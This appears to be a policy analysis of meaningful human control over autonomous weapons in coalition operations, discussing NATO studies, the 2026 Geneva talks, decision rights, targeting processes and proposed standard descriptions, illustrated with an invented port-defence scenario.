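A good result on one dimension does not make up for a bad result on another. A crew that has ten minutes but no cancel button does not control the shot, and neither does a crew that can cancel but does not know what the symbol represents. The Patriot crew in 2003 were free to hold fire and had the means to do so, but they understood too little of the situation. Partners should therefore look at the weakest of the six entries first and should never rely on an average.

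### What HFM-330 concluded

The group's final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector, a trade publication, summarises the findings from NATO's press release. The group found broad consensus that future battlefields need meaningful human control, but different views of what it means in practice. It treats control as something people, machines and organisations produce together through work at every phase of a system's life, not as a simple attribute of a weapon.

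The report identifies 17 possible methods for ensuring control, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations. A "holistic bowtie model" relates these methods at the level of the individual, system, organisation and society. The group found no universal solution and hopes that its methods will lead to further research. A NATO member could use the list to find ideas for its own weapons, but could not yet cite the report to an ally as proof that a weapon is under adequate control.

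The report also sorts control by three questions that could go on a form: whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, whether one person or several do so, and whether they act on the system directly or indirectly. The second question is especially awkward in a coalition. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. At the port, the radar operators and the battery's crew each control their own equipment, but neither team is responsible for finding out whether anyone is aboard the boat.

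### Limits set in advance and supervision during the attack

In 2020 SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues. It described three kinds of measure with which people can control an autonomous weapon:

- Limits on the weapon restrict what it can do, for example the types of target it may attack, how long it may operate and how far it may travel. They also include devices that shut it down if something goes wrong.
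- Limits on the place and time of use keep the weapon away from people it might harm. A commander can use it only where and when there are no civilians, or can keep them out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones.
- Human supervision lets people watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

Forces can combine these measures. The attack on the island relied entirely on limits, while the port battery relies mainly on its crew. A partner who demands "more human control" could therefore mean a smaller firing sector, a closed harbour or a second officer, and should specify which.

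The limits are mostly control in advance, whereas supervision is control in real time. Boardman and McNeish say real-time control may be impossible or undesirable because an enemy may jam the radio link, the weapon may have to react faster than a person can, there may be more weapons than people can watch, or the information may be too complex for anyone to digest. Most of these could happen at the port in one night. People then have to control the system beforehand, through instructions about what it may do in each situation and when it has to abort.

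Control in advance depends much more on foresight than supervision does. A commander who relies on limits needs to know what will be in front of the weapon later, rather than what is there now, and that knowledge goes out of date. One of HFM-330's sample requirements is that the system must give people the information to understand the likely future situation in which it will act without supervision.

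When civilians are moving, the commander can estimate how long a report that the area is clear will stay valid. If the nearest civilian vessel is a distance *d* from the firing area and can travel at speed *v*, the area stays clear for at least *d* ÷ *v*. Suppose a patrol finds no civilian vessel within 12 kilometres of the harbour mouth, and the fastest ferry in the region travels at 10 metres a second. No ferry can arrive for 20 minutes, so if State A limits its automatic mode to 15 minutes after each patrol, ferry passengers are protected even if the crew isn't watching. If the mode stays on all night, the commander can't rely on the patrol's report after the first 20 minutes, and the ferry's safety then depends on the crew.

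Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who considers control over a weapon's design more stringent than control during use, because an operator may not understand why the machine behaves as it does. His point applies to the officer who sees only symbols. But a designer cannot know that a ferry route will run beside this particular battery, so someone nearer the harbour still has to set the sector and the hours.

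Partners can exchange limits more easily than they can describe supervision. State A can send State B its firing sector, target types and 15-minute rule the day before, and B's planners can compare them with the ferry timetable. They can also check afterwards whether the battery fired outside those limits. Supervision takes place in A's control room, and its quality depends on how tired and how suspicious the crew are at the time. But supervision is the only one of the three measures that can deal with a ferry whose captain ignores the exclusion zone.

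### Sharkey's levels and a rule for choosing among them

Noel Sharkey's five levels of supervision run from the most human control to the least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person has to approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
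5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

State A's battery is at level 3 in approval mode and level 4 in automatic mode. The loop terms don't distinguish level 2, where a person has to compare several targets, from level 3, where the person only has to agree with one the computer has already picked. Sharkey worried that people at level 3 would simply accept the computer's choice, and the experiments on human approval give some support to that worry. State B's rule of one approval per target permits level 3, so the people approving targets may deliberate less than B's ministers think.

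Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, have proposed a rule for choosing among the levels. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they reject a single level for all weapons but argue that a person must always be able to serve as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, as someone a court can hold responsible, and as the moral agent who makes decisions about life and property. An officer with only nominal control fails in at least the first of these roles, even if a court could still convict that officer.

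Under their rule, the strictest levels apply by default, because nobody can be certain how an autonomous weapon will behave in conditions that its makers never tested. A state that wants to use a lower level has to make the case for it, and may do so only in cases that an international agreement lists as exceptions. At the port, State A would need a listed exception for its automatic mode. Defence against incoming drones is a strong candidate, since few people object to a machine that shoots down other machines, but defence against boats that may have people aboard is a weak one. The result would be very similar to State C's rule.

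One objection to a strict default is that, with ten seconds for each check, most of the forty drones would get through and kill people. Exceptions would therefore have to be in place before the attack. Another objection is that Sharkey's levels leave out limits set in advance. The munition over the empty island is at level 5, the worst grade, although it could hardly harm a civilian, while an officer who hurriedly approves shots over a crowded harbour is at level 3. A default based on the levels alone would forbid the safer attack and come much closer to allowing the more dangerous one.

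States have not agreed on a list of exceptions, and the diplomacy in Geneva is unlikely to produce one before 2028. A coalition could still use the same structure in its own orders. Approval would be the default, and the partners would list exceptions by target type, area and hours, for example "automatic fire at drones only, seaward of the breakwater, from dusk until dawn".

### What states agreed in 2026

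The Geneva expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The following week its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats that the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

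The position of the word "human" was deliberate. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, had asked for it to apply to both "judgment" and "control". In the chair's account it still applies only to "judgment". A state could therefore argue that an officer supplies the judgment and software limits supply the control.

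The same statement lists what the draft then contained under this heading:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the attack complies with legal obligations and ethical considerations;
- limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
- an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters;
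- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

All three kinds of measure from the 2020 study are present. The limits on scale are the easiest part of human control to express in numbers, because an area, a period and a maximum number of engagements can be sent in a data message without needing a theory of autonomy.

The group removed other parts of the text before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer refers to ethical considerations, to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had objected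 in January when the wording on predictability was deleted from the December draft. That wording was back by September, but the group then removed it again.

The loss matters because the ability to predict a system is one of NATO's six dimensions, and most control exercised in advance depends on it. According to the chair, the report still contains measures that depend on people being able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Such understanding partly overlaps with the ability to predict the system, but a crew may understand what a missile does to a boat without knowing which boats the battery will select.

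The group also settled on a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record on the day of adoption that it depends on what a system is capable of, not on what it was designed for. He read "specific group of targets" as a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, which is much how a similar term is used in the American directive. His test of capability is clearer than the directive's mixture of capability and intention. But it seems to cover State A's battery in either mode, since the battery can select and engage targets by itself whenever the crew turns the switch, so knowing that the battery meets the Geneva characterisation would not tell a partner which mode is on.

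Allies already differ over the text. Türkiye, a NATO member, stated before adoption that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also insisted that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits a human authorised earlier. Britain welcomed the report the following week without interpreting the phrase. Russia, at the same session, wanted each state to decide the specific forms and methods of control for itself.

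By September, 76 states had expressed support for negotiating binding rules. They included 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so that is not enough. Its Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, gave the expert group another two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Turkish news site Anews reports that the group will work through 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but this is not guaranteed.

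Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Anews also reported that the Red Cross regretted states' failure to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. The ICRC (2026) had recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly in its working paper for the September session. State C's rule is stricter because it also covers a boat that the battery attacks as an object while people are on board.

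A separate series of conferences, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produces political recommendations instead of law. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented at the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed the final document. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories recommend that armed forces document their decision-making so they can trace responsibility for the use of automated weapons. For those 35 states, this partly replaces the traceability that the Geneva text lost. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said at the summit that the "human in the loop" rule was outdated and did not hold even for today's conventional weapons. He wanted rules that define responsibility across the whole chain of command.

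A coalition can use the Geneva text now, whatever its legal status turns out to be. It provides headings that states as far apart as the United States, Russia and China have accepted, so a government cannot easily dismiss a partner's question under those headings as eccentric. State B can ask for the battery's target types, sector, hours and maximum number of engagements, citing a report that A's own diplomats approved.

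The headings do not set specific values. Under the December draft, people should be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", which could mean before launch, before impact or before the next shot. Those responsible should also be able to "adequately" anticipate its effects. Neither term would settle whether 25 seconds is enough for the crew at the port. None of this obliges a state to tell its partners how it has filled in the headings, and Türkiye stated for the record that the report does not require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

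The phrase "responsible chain of command" also causes difficulty when the weapon, the radar and the commander belong to different states. The port has three national chains of command and a coalition chain on top of them, so "a human" who assesses the attack could be any of several people who answer to different governments.

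## Decision rights: which nation and which commander may decide

The order "A human decides before any weapon fires at a boat" leaves out which post makes the decision, which government that person answers to, and where that person's authority comes from. Suppose the coalition at the port issues this order. On the night the small boat heads for the harbour mouth, three officers read it differently, and each reading fits the wording. A lieutenant from State A approves the shot, which satisfies the order. The officer from State C who commands the port's defences thought the order meant her. State B's liaison officer expected a call because B's radar had found the boat.

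These details may determine whether the battery fires. A's lieutenant may approve any target that meets the battery's criteria, but C's commander would first have asked whether anyone was aboard, and B's officer might have refused to let the battery use the track.

### Decision rights and the three dimensions of command

In *Understanding Command and Control*, a book from the Pentagon's research programme on command, Alberts and Hayes (2006) say that a decision right belongs to whoever others accept as the authoritative source on a particular choice in particular circumstances. That acceptance may rest on law, regulation, custom, role, merit or force of personality. A person or an organisation can hold a decision right, so a lieutenant, a headquarters and a state can each have them.

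The book describes any way of running a force along three dimensions:

- the allocation of decision rights, or who may choose what;
- the patterns of interaction, or who communicates with whom;
- the distribution of information, or who knows what.

The allocation of decision rights is the most fundamental factor, because it shapes who talks to whom and therefore who learns what. But events can change the allocation. When an enemy ambushes a unit, its commander reacts before telling headquarters, and may take over decisions that the plan gave to someone else. Alberts and Hayes therefore study how an organisation actually works, which may differ from its rules. For example, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 formally belonged to a battalion but made the decision alone.

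The chains of command in a coalition may not lead to one person. Alberts and Hayes observe that coalition forces often look like a hierarchy, though each contingent follows goals and rules of engagement from its own capital. They conclude that such operations can achieve unity of purpose, which is weaker than unity of command. For example, partners may all want to keep a harbour open without having settled whose permission a lieutenant there needs.

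### NATO's command maturity model

A NATO research group used the three dimensions to build a command maturity model, which the International C2 Institute's *Codes of Best Practice* dates to 2010. The model ranks coalitions by how much their members hand decision rights to the group, communicate with each other and share information. The table follows NATO's final draft, but its examples from the port are invented.

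| Approach | What members hand to the group | Contact and shared information | At the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflicted | Nothing | None | A and B fire at the same drone without knowing it |
| 2. De-conflicted | The setting of constraints | Very limited contact, information about boundaries | A defends the harbour mouth and B the airfield |
| 3. Coordinated | A process for linking their plans | Limited contact, information about the linked tasks | B passes tracks to A, and each decides on its own shots |
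| 4. Collaborative | A joint process and one shared plan | Broad contact, information across the shared tasks | One plan settles which battery fires at which kind of target |
| 5. Edge | No fixed allocation, members take up rights as needed | Unlimited contact, all relevant information available | The crew with the best picture and the best shot fires |

A coalition's maturity level depends on how many of these approaches it can use and whether it can tell when to switch. At level 3 it can switch between de-conflicted and coordinated command, and at level 5 it can use every approach from de-conflicted to edge. An earlier working paper, NATO's *Description of Maturity Levels for NNEC C2*, places the real transfer of decision rights at the collaborative level, where members let the group set a common intent and a single plan. At the lower levels a state accepts limits on its decisions but still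 makes them itself.

The edge approach fits badly with national rules on weapons. If crews take up decision rights as the situation requires, State B's minister may be unable to tell parliament afterwards who was entitled to approve a shot. But the model doesn't require a coalition to go that far, and NATO warns that capabilities a force doesn't need have drawbacks. *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* (Alberts, 2017) reports that in later NATO experiments, two well-chosen approaches served almost as well as three or more. The port's defenders could therefore use one shared plan against drones while each nation makes its own decisions about boats.

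The case studies behind the model include Hurricane Katrina, the Indian Ocean tsunami, and operations in Bosnia and Kosovo. They are relevant to how well organisations cooperate but are weak evidence about who should approve a missile shot.

### One target in NATO's targeting process

For planned attacks, NATO doctrine sets out the decisions in more detail. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine who directed air and artillery strikes in Afghanistan, describes the process in the doctrine's 2008 edition in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*. Suppose the coalition is a NATO operation and its next target is a shed on the enemy coast where workers load explosives into boats.

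The North Atlantic Council makes the political decision first, by approving broad target sets such as "military supply and storage". The Council decides by consensus among all member states, so any member can block a set at this stage. The joint force commander, who runs the operation, turns the Council's goals into military ones and must get the Council's approval for any target outside the approved sets.

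The commander's staff then work out how to stop the boat attacks. They collect information on the shed, including who lives nearby. In a step called validation, they check that an attack would serve the commander's goals, comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and rest on credible intelligence. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires them to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Military lawyers normally advise on these points, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to make such advisers available. The staff nominate the shed for approval and rank it against other targets.

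Next, the staff compare the available weapons, and the joint force commander, usually with the help of a targeting board, assigns one to strike the shed. This also determines which nation will carry out the strike, so if the task goes to State B's aircraft, State B's rules and caveats apply. The unit plans the mission in detail, and its commander approves the use of a particular weapon against the shed. The pilot or operator makes a last check before releasing it, and afterwards the staff assess the damage.

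Roorda considers one of these decisions central, namely the last one after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. For a cruise missile that its crew can re-programme in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform that searches an area for tanks and fires on its own, it comes when the platform launches. The person who makes this decision needs to know:

- the present situation;
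- how the weapon will behave;
- how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the orders and the law require.

Roorda concludes that people still control a weapon that finds its own targets, because someone decides to launch it under conditions that planners have examined. In his view, the weapon itself doesn't need to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain. The attack must comply with the law, but compliance can come from the weapon's abilities or from the way people use it.

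The argument works well for the shed and the empty island with one radar, but it is weaker when planners have approved only a category of target. Roorda distinguishes a specific target, such as enemy vehicle X at location Y, from any enemy vehicle of a certain type. When a vehicle of the approved type appears, NATO's process normally requires staff to collect more data and get approval from an official with engagement authority. A weapon that selects the vehicle on its own skips this second approval. Planners can compensate by narrowing the area, the period and the types of target, as Roorda recommends. He also notes that commanders may, paradoxically, restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one, because they understand less well how it will react.

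Much of the fighting at the port would fall outside this process. The current edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) does not apply to close combat and does not limit self-defence. Member states also accept the text with reservations. Belgium, for example, objects to a diagram that, in its view, doesn't properly show that the law of armed conflict still applies in self-defence. A battery crew with 25 seconds has to rely on decisions that commanders made before the attack.

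### Engagement authority and the national veto

Commanders delegate engagement authority, the right to order or permit fire, because a headquarters cannot approve every shot in a fast attack. The officer in charge of air defence for a region might delegate it to a sector commander, who delegates it to a battery for one class of target, in one area, for one night. The battery's crew can then fire without asking for approval, but the sector commander can still take the authority back.

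Officers can delegate only the authority they hold. If State A lent its battery to the coalition without the right to fire at boats, State C's officer cannot give the lieutenant that right, even with operational control of the battery. The lieutenant therefore needs both an order or permission from the coalition and the freedom to act on it under State A's national rules.

Some decisions stay with governments even when their forces are fully integrated. Since 2017, Belgian and Dutch fighters have taken turns guarding the airspace of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. If an airliner is hijacked, the country it is flying over still decides whether to use force against it. A Belgian pilot would therefore need a Dutch minister's decision over Rotterdam and a Belgian minister's over Antwerp.

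Many coalition air headquarters also have national representatives called red card holders. Each can withhold their own state's forces from a target because of the law, a national caveat or government policy. This veto keeps the state out of the attack but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If State B's representative refuses to bomb the shed, the commander can still give the task to State A.

The value of a red card also depends on the information its holder has. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up and killed at least 70 people, many of them civilians. A Dutch red card holder could have refused the target, but the Dutch relied heavily on American information about the site. In Alberts and Hayes's terms, the Netherlands held a decision right without a matching share of the information.

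If a weapon selects its target after launch, the representative can veto only the target type, the area, the period or the weapon itself, not the specific target. State B's representative could accept a munition that attacks one type of military radar on an empty island but refuse the same munition over a town. For the port, B would need to extend its veto to the use of its radar data, because B's own weapons may never fire.

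### Short terms that already fix what people must check

In air defence, allies already share three weapons control statuses, which are short terms for how much someone must check before a crew fires. A crew may shoot at an unknown aircraft under *weapons free* but not under *weapons tight*, while *weapons hold* allows a crew to fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Commanders can set different statuses for different kinds of aircraft, for example free for drones and tight for aeroplanes. In American practice, a subordinate commander may impose a stricter status locally but not a looser one. A coalition could use the same rule to let State B tighten its own crews' status without asking permission.

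Close air support is an air attack on enemies near friendly troops. A trained controller, who may come from another state than the aircrew, clears the aircraft to release its weapons. There are three types of control:

- *Type 1*: the controller clears each attack separately and must see both the attacking aircraft and the target.
- *Type 2*: the controller clears each attack separately but does not have to see both, and may rely on a scout, a drone or another source for the target's position.
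- *Type 3*: the controller gives one clearance for several attacks within a single engagement, under stated restrictions, such as target type, area and time.

Under Type 3, the aircrew choose when to attack within the restrictions, and the controller follows the engagement and can call it off. The controller says "cleared to engage" for Type 3 and "cleared hot" to permit a single attack under Types 1 and 2. An aircrew that hears the wrong phrase knows there has been a mistake before it releases a weapon.

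These expressions work partly because there are few of them and each one leads to an action. A crew can act on "weapons tight" without a theory of human control. Practice also helps. Alberts and Hayes point out that groups that have worked together develop a specialised language and common procedures, and decide much faster than new groups. Drills let an organisation work out part of its response before an emergency. A controller and a pilot who have never met can work together because both have rehearsed the same exchange many times.

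Neither set of terms was made for machines that choose targets. "Weapons tight", for example, doesn't specify whether a person or a computer has to identify the target as hostile. In 2003 the Patriot computer labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew accepted the label. A stricter status might not have saved the aircraft, because the crew fired in self-defence, which even weapons hold allows.

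The statuses also control the decision to fire, so they affect a weapon in flight only if someone can still send it instructions. Suppose State A launches a loitering munition under weapons free at 10:00 and the coalition changes to weapons tight at 10:10. The battery's crew hear the change, but a munition without a radio link continues to operate under weapons free. Air defenders already have separate orders for missiles in flight. "Cease fire" means they stop firing but let those missiles continue, while "hold fire" also requires them to stop the missiles if they can. These orders would suit a loitering munition better than the three statuses do, provided it can receive them.

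Under Type 3 control, a controller clears an aircrew to attack within set limits and can stop the attack. The same arrangement could be applied to an autonomous weapon, but it would lack the aircrew's judgment. If a bus drives into the area, the pilots may recognise it and hold their fire even if the restrictions don't mention buses. An autonomous munition will avoid the bus only if its designers designed it to, or if the controller sees the bus in time. To give both Type 3 clearance, the controller would need to set a smaller area or a narrower target type for the munition.

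### Whether a machine can hold a decision right

An officer who switches State A's battery to automatic permits its computer to fire at objects that meet certain criteria. He might call this delegating the decision, but a colonel who delegates a decision to a captain gives it to someone who can refuse an unlawful order, notice that the situation no longer fits the instructions, and explain the decision to an inquiry. A court can punish the captain, and the colonel remains responsible for supervision. The computer may record why an object met the criteria, but it cannot be held responsible for the permission or the shot.

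Several American writers on command want people to keep making the decisions. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* expects highly autonomous technology to change how forces observe, interpret and act, but says the decision phase will still need a human "on the loop". The National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* argues that human judgment should define command authority under all conditions, and that passive monitoring is not enough. In a paper summarised by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), Robert Bunker argues that machines have no morals or emotions and that mission command was written for people.

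Bunker's point is true but doesn't settle the matter, because a headquarters has no emotions either, yet Alberts and Hayes allow organisations to hold decision rights. The relevant difference between an organisation and a computer is that an organisation consists of people, whom a court can question and a government can dismiss. If a headquarters makes a terrible decision, an inquiry can find out who proposed it and who signed it. An inquiry into a computer's decision also leads to the people who designed the computer, bought it, set its criteria and switched it on.

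The opposing view, that people can delegate decision rights to machines, comes from the same line of research that produced the term. *C2 Approach Agility Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015) describes autonomy as an approach to command because it delegates decision rights and access to information to the autonomous entity. Alberts repeated in 2017 that designing and operating autonomous systems involves such delegations, whose consequences people don't yet understand well. He wanted commanders, policymakers and buyers to consider explicitly which decision rights they give to "non-human entities".

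One good reason for this view is that planners who list only people may miss where a choice is actually made. In the port's automatic mode, an officer sets the criteria at dusk, but at two in the morning the software determines whether a particular boat meets them. A chart that shows the computer as a decision point prompts planners to ask what data it receives and who can overrule it. Alberts also cites the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships share radar data. One unit can activate common rules under which computers recommend engagements to each ship, based on calculations for the whole force. If the ships belonged to different states, such software could influence which state's missile is fired, even though no government had meant to give up that choice.

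However, if the computer is called a holder of decision rights, State A could tell B that "the system" approved the shot, and B would still not know whom to ask about it. The two views are compatible if the partners separate the choice a machine makes from the authority behind it. They can record that the computer selects among small boats under a permission that a named post granted and can withdraw. This keeps the useful part of Alberts's description without implying that the computer could be held accountable for a mistake.

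Naming a person doesn't guarantee that a court could convict anyone. Most war crimes require intent and knowledge, so an officer who chose the criteria carefully and in good faith may have committed no crime even if the battery sinks a ferry. Roorda notes that worries about unpunished wrongdoing in war are not unique to these weapons. The officer can still explain the decision, lose command or face discipline, and the state can pay compensation.

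Military doctrine doesn't always identify the person responsible. The Space Review criticizes the US Space Force's April 2025 doctrine for not specifying who would hold legal and operational authority if an autonomous spacecraft chose to approach a hostile one.

### A weapon that passes from one state to another in flight

The hardest case is a weapon launched under one state's authority that finds its target after another state has taken control. Suppose State A launches a loitering munition at 10:00. A's officers have approved attacks on one type of enemy radar within a certain area until 10:40. At 10:15, control passes to an operator from State B, whose ground station has better reception. At 10:25, the munition detects a matching radar, and B's camera shows that the radar is now beside a clinic.

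The technical handover doesn't determine who may approve the attack. Tactical control might let B's operator direct the munition's movements but not give them the right to let it strike. One possible rule keeps A's approval valid until impact. This is accurate if nobody can call the munition off, but then B's operator can watch the munition without having any real control over it. In that case, State B should not tell its parliament that one of its own people approved the strike.

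Alternatively, engagement authority could pass to B together with the controls. B's rule requires a person to approve each target, so the munition would have to wait for a decision, and B's operator would need the right to make it. Roorda's test supports this arrangement if the operator can still stop the munition, because State B now has the last chance to influence the attack. But neither side can make a properly informed decision alone, because the knowledge on Roorda's list is split between A's officers, who know how they programmed the munition and how good the intelligence was, and B's operator, who knows about the clinic.

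The partners could therefore require agreement from both. A's approval would define the outer limits, B's operator would have to confirm the particular radar, and either could cancel. They would also have to agree on what the munition does if no confirmation arrives. If it attacks after a countdown, B has only a veto, which an enemy can remove by jamming the link. If it disarms itself, jamming saves the radar and A loses a munition, but only this option is compatible with B's rule on approval.

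State A might accept this over a coast with clinics but refuse it over open sea, where a lost confirmation could let an enemy ship escape. In that case, A could keep control of the munition itself and accept the poorer reception. Even after a handover, A could still face legal questions because it supplied the weapon and set its criteria, and the rules on state responsibility for assistance may apply. Belgium and the Netherlands face a simpler version of this problem when a fighter crosses their shared border, because the pilot can ask the second country's government for a decision and turn away if none comes.

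## Proposals for a standard description of an autonomous function

If State A hands control of a munition in flight to State B, B's operator needs to know beforehand what the munition will do if no confirmation arrives. A standard description would give such facts in a fixed set of fields that every partner fills in the same way. Several groups have published proposals for one since 2014, but most offer concepts or questions that an officer would still have to turn into a form.

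### The 2014 guidance and Williams's definition

Kuptel and Williams (2014) called for a standard in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, policy guidance from a research campaign of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which works on the alliance's future capabilities, led the project. Contributors were the Czech Republic, Poland, Britain and the United States, along with Austria, Finland and Switzerland, which were then outside NATO. The guidance is a recommendation and does not bind the contributing states.

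Its argument starts from national differences over how to use autonomy and what to allow within a state's borders. Coalition partners therefore need to understand which functions are autonomous, which decision rights technology holds, and how the systems can interact with people and other machines. Kuptel and Williams recommend "an agreed standard for expressing level of human control". They do not provide a form, but they list five factors that help to settle how much control people should keep:

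- the type of decision that passes to the machine;
- the command relationship between the person and the machine;
- the operating environment;
- the risk if the machine makes the wrong decision;
- the military benefit of giving the function to a machine.

The first three could be entered on a form as facts, but risk and benefit are judgements, and two governments could assess them differently in good faith. State A might record that its battery's automatic mode lets it engage 28 more drones in two minutes, and State B could accept that number but disagree that it justifies the mode.

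The guidance defines autonomous functioning in the usual way, as completing a task without human intervention, but adds that the behaviour results from programming that interacts with the outside world. Andrew Williams explained each part of the definition in a chapter of the 2015 book by Williams and Scharre. He argues that autonomy describes how a machine relates to a task and to the conditions around it, and is not a property like mass or temperature, so the word should be applied to a function and not to a whole machine. He compares "autonomous system" with "radio-enabled platform", a label that made sense only while radios were rare.

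Williams also explains why adding detail to a scale does not produce a good description. A NASA scheme that he reviews has eight levels for each of four stages (observing, orienting, deciding and acting), which gives 4,096 possible profiles, and a machine's profile depends on how the analyst has divided up its functions. He prefers plain sentences that name the function and define the system's boundary. In one of his examples, the designers of a reconnaissance system have made the aircraft's flight, target selection and data processing autonomous. In another, a bomb-disposal system that is part of a larger defence system works autonomously within limits that the staff of a control station set.

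For the port, such a sentence would be "State A's battery selects targets and launches interceptors without approval, within limits that its crew sets, as part of a defence that an officer from State C commands." A listener can understand it without knowing any scale.

The definition has a loophole, however. Like NATO's glossary, it separates autonomous functions from automated ones, and Williams thinks that most defence systems now called autonomous are really automatic. State A could so argue that its battery has no autonomous function to describe because it applies preset criteria. Williams considers the distinction almost irrelevant to how much control people should have. A coalition's form should therefore cover every function that a machine performs without human input, whether or not the rules are fixed.

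Chris Mayer, who teaches philosophy at the US Military Academy, adopts the definition in his chapter on ethics in the same book, and Scharre and Horowitz cite the 2014 guidance for its focus on functions. These researchers come from a fairly small circle, and their use of the work is not evidence of how the wording would work between command posts.

### Scharre and Horowitz's three dimensions

In their 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz separate three meanings of autonomy that people often mix together: the command relationship between person and machine, which they describe with the loop terms, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. The three vary independently. A toaster and a landmine both use a simple mechanical switch, and both work without a human once someone has activated them. They differ only in what the switch does, which in a landmine is to set off an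 explosive.

On these dimensions, State A's battery is "human on the loop, rule-based, selects and fires at drones and small boats". State B learns that nobody approves each shot, and State C learns that boats are among the targets. Neither learns where and for how long the battery may fire, or whom to call.

Complexity is the hardest of the three to record on a form. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that there are no clear boundaries between "automatic", "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" machines, so two officers could describe the same weapon differently. Partners could replace these labels with a question that has a definite answer, such as whether the software can change its own behaviour after its last test.

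### CNA's 13 dimensions

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, approached the problem from the opposite direction. They work for CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre, and two Navy offices sponsored the study. Instead of starting with a theory, they collected 4,641 concerns about autonomous systems from almost 200 documents. These included military targeting doctrine, papers by campaigners against autonomous weapons, and studies of facial recognition, which also picks one object out of many. After removing duplicates and points that nobody could measure or test, they had 565 questions, which they sorted into 13 dimensions:

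- *Terms:* whether everyone uses the same words.
- *People:* legal accountability without gaps, the design of the human-machine team, and training.
- *The machine's freedom:* the degree of autonomy, the need for it, and command and control.
- *Surroundings:* protected persons and objects, and the duration and area of the mission.
- *Evidence:* records of the system's development, records of its operation, and the adequacy of tests.
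- *Rights:* civil and natural rights, including protection from biased data.

The five broader headings before "Rights" were added here for convenience and are not CNA's. The questions are meant for two groups of users. A commander can use them as a checklist before an operation. For example, one question is whether the system can report a malfunction to its operator. If the enemy or the weather might interrupt communications, the commander has to reduce that risk or accept it. An official who buys weapons can turn a question into a contract requirement. "Can the system recognise a Red Cross symbol?" becomes "The system shall recognise a Red Cross symbol", and the supplier has to prove that it does.

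Stumborg and colleagues stress that these are matters to consider and that no system has to satisfy all of them. They recommend that the Pentagon keep the questions as a standard list for all its services and publish as much of it as possible, partly to attract allies and partners. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-Making* announced the study to the school's readers, but this does not show that any commander has used the checklist.

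The list helps a force examine its own weapon. An ally needs the answers, and if the answer to the question about malfunctions were only "yes", State B would still not know how quickly the warning arrives or who receives it.

### The IEEE framework and the European Defence Agency's case

The standards arm of IEEE, an international association of engineers, widened the description to cover a weapon's whole life, not only its use. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) is a 63-page white paper on the decisions that people make about autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. IEEE presents the framework as a detailed way to identify the technical conditions for meeting legal requirements, guide ethical discussion, and determine human responsibility and accountability. It is not a technical standard, so manufacturers cannot certify a weapon against it. For the port, the life-cycle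 view suggests adding to a form the name of the office that last approved the battery's targeting criteria, since the lieutenant on duty probably did not write them.

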